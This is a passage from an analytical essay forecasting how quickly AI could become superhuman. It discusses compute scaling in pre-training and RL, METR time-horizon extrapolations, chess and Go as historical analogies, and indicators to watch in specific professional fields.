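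Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is close and will more likely than not speed up progress a lot. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once that happens. His forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down.

The loop's growth depends on how long each turn takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. The paper argues that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this time rapidly approaches zero. The largest pre-training runs take three or four months, so a loop that depended on them could turn only three or four times a year. RL runs and small experiments are quicker. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require infinite growth, though, because a few very productive turns could be enough to pass the best human experts.

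The faster forecasts are not independent. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to revise their expectations, including Patel, the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Yet METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR has misread it, several of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

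Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he is not predicting slow progress either. These two abilities would be good tests of whether progress is spreading to tasks that developers did not train for.

### What each explanation predicts

None of these forecasters says much about which stage of training will produce the gains, but that affects what happens if one input stops growing. If both budgets grow steadily, ability rises by the same amount every year if the stages stack, and by a larger amount each year if they compound. For example, if a and b are both 1 and c is 0.2 in the earlier formula for compounding, and both budgets grow fourfold a year from their starting values, ability rises by 1.28 in the first year, 1.42 in the second and 1.57 in the third. Without the c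 term, it would rise by 1.20 every year.

If pre-training stopped growing after the second year, the third year's gain would fall from 1.57 to 0.75 under compounding, and from 1.20 to 0.60 under stacking. The halt would therefore reduce the gain more under compounding, even though each increase in RL would still add more than under stacking.

Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds the same amount of ability, RL's yearly contribution would then fall to between a quarter and a seventh of what it was in early 2025.

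| Explanation | Pre-training stops growing | RL reaches the size of pre-training | Both keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stages compound | Gains slow sharply, and RL's return stops rising | Gains slow, but each further increase in RL is worth more while pre-training grows | Gains accelerate, most of all in fields with automatic checks |
| Pre-training sets the level | Gains shrink in every field as RL brings out what is left | Little changes | Fields with plenty of text improve together as loss falls |
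| RL and longer thinking did most | Little changes in fields with automatic checks | Gains slow sharply unless inference compute makes up for it | Gains continue at the pace of the whole budget, and fields without checks stay behind |
| Better methods did most | Little changes if only the budget stops growing | Little changes | Gains follow the pace of research, with larger budgets helping mainly through experiments |

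The table treats each explanation as the whole truth, so real results will probably fall somewhere between the rows. The first column resembles what has already happened at OpenAI, where loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3 while ability rose quickly. This matches the predictions in the last two rows.

Pachocki has proposed a more deliberate halt, in which companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI better. Unlike a budget freeze, this limit would also stop companies from using better pre-training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering and saving up such methods. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, models could quickly get back close to the old trend.

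A company under a cap would also have more reason to scale up RL. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the cap would delay superhuman performance by much less than the compounding or pre-training explanations imply. But Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent further RL depends on better pre-training.

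The second row, with both inputs growing, is the most favourable case for the original inference, because fields with plenty of text would then improve together. In the third row, mathematics is a poor guide to any field without automatic checks. Compounding means the two-year figure could be too long or too short. A field with good checks could improve faster than mathematics did, since RL would now start from better base models, while a field without such checks would miss both RL's direct gains and the extra gains from combining RL with larger pre-training.

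### How far away is a month-long time horizon?

METR's time horizons seem to offer a firmer way to predict when models will reach a given ability. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on the tasks studied by Kinniment and colleagues. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a month-long horizon in nine to ten months, around September 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028.

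The starting point is also uncertain. Errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would take a bit over four months at the faster rate.

A larger problem is that the 27-hour horizon applies only to self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. On OpenAI's everyday research tasks, the horizon was probably around two hours in October. Going from two hours to a working month takes 6.4 doublings, which is 23 months at the faster rate and nearly four years at the slower one. Since the horizon seems to be growing more slowly on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, the longer estimate may be more accurate.

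Even a correct forecast of when models will reach a month-long time horizon wouldn't give the date of superhuman performance. A model with a 50% time horizon of a month fails half of the month-long tasks. The measure compares models with skilled professionals, not with the best people in the field. It also scores each task only as done or not done, so a brilliant solution counts no more than an adequate one.

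Models can also be superhuman well before they can work for a month. They proved famous theorems when their software horizon was at most 27 hours, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. But a model might work for a month without a serious mistake and produce a legal strategy no better than an average lawyer's. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks. Time horizons are best for estimating when AI can take over longer projects and much less useful for estimating how good the results will be.

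### How long it took in chess and Go

In both chess and Go, we can trace the full progression of programs from competent to superhuman play. Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered tournaments against club players in 1967. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs therefore took 30 years to go from club player to champion, including 14 years after reaching master level.

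The last stage took so long partly because the range of human skill is wide. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds in a player's favour by ten. A master is rated about 2,200 and a world champion about 2,800, so the champion would score about 97% against the master. In other fields, AI that already performs like a solid professional may similarly be far from matching the best experts.

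Progress in Go was much faster. In 2012 the program Zen beat a leading professional, Masaki Takemiya, but only with a head start of four stones. Four years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, with no head start. Progress had accelerated because the method changed. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved through RL, and during a game it searched through possible continuations. These three parts resemble the pre-training, RL and inference compute of a reasoning model.

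A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. RL could therefore replace the imitation stage in Go, and later in chess. A forecaster extrapolating from Go programs before 2012 would have expected superhuman play to take much longer, and one extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero would have expected superhuman performance in other fields within weeks.

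Both games are misleading guides to professional work. A computer can simulate them perfectly, play millions of games and know who won each one. Few professions can be simulated and scored this way, and most of what a doctor needs to know is not contained in any set of rules. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero's success without human data is weak evidence about whether language models could do without pre-training.

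A system can be better than every human on average and still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any professional, using a trick that another program had discovered. In Go such a weakness loses a game, but in medicine or law it could matter more than the system's average performance.

### Signs to watch in a given field

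For someone trying to judge a particular field, the following would be more informative than a general date:

- **Rare successes.** Experts could check whether a model ever produces first-rate work in 100 or 1,000 attempts. If it does, and someone can reliably pick out the good attempts, improvement could look sudden, as it did in mathematics. If it never does, RL has little to build on.
- **Speed in log-odds at a fixed cost.** A field that gains 0.5 a month is moving as fast as competition mathematics did in 2024. The evaluator should keep the tasks and the spending limit the same, so that longer thinking doesn't pass for a better model.
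- **A grader that experts trust on the newest models.** The AI judges of freelance work failed this test. Once a grader agrees with experts on new work, developers can use it for large-scale RL, and the field will become much more like mathematics.
- **Scores with no written reasoning.** If these rise along with the ordinary scores, better base models are probably contributing, and related fields should improve too. If only the scores with long reasoning rise, the gains may depend on training for that particular kind of task.
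- **Comparisons with the best people.** Passing an exam or satisfying an ordinary client shows competence. To show superhuman performance, leading experts would have to do the same tasks with the same information, and judges who don't know which work came from AI would have to prefer the AI's.
- **Experts acting on the results.** METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI ability useful in November. Once researchers start choosing AI-designed tests over their own, models will have become good at a kind of judgment that no current benchmark measures well.
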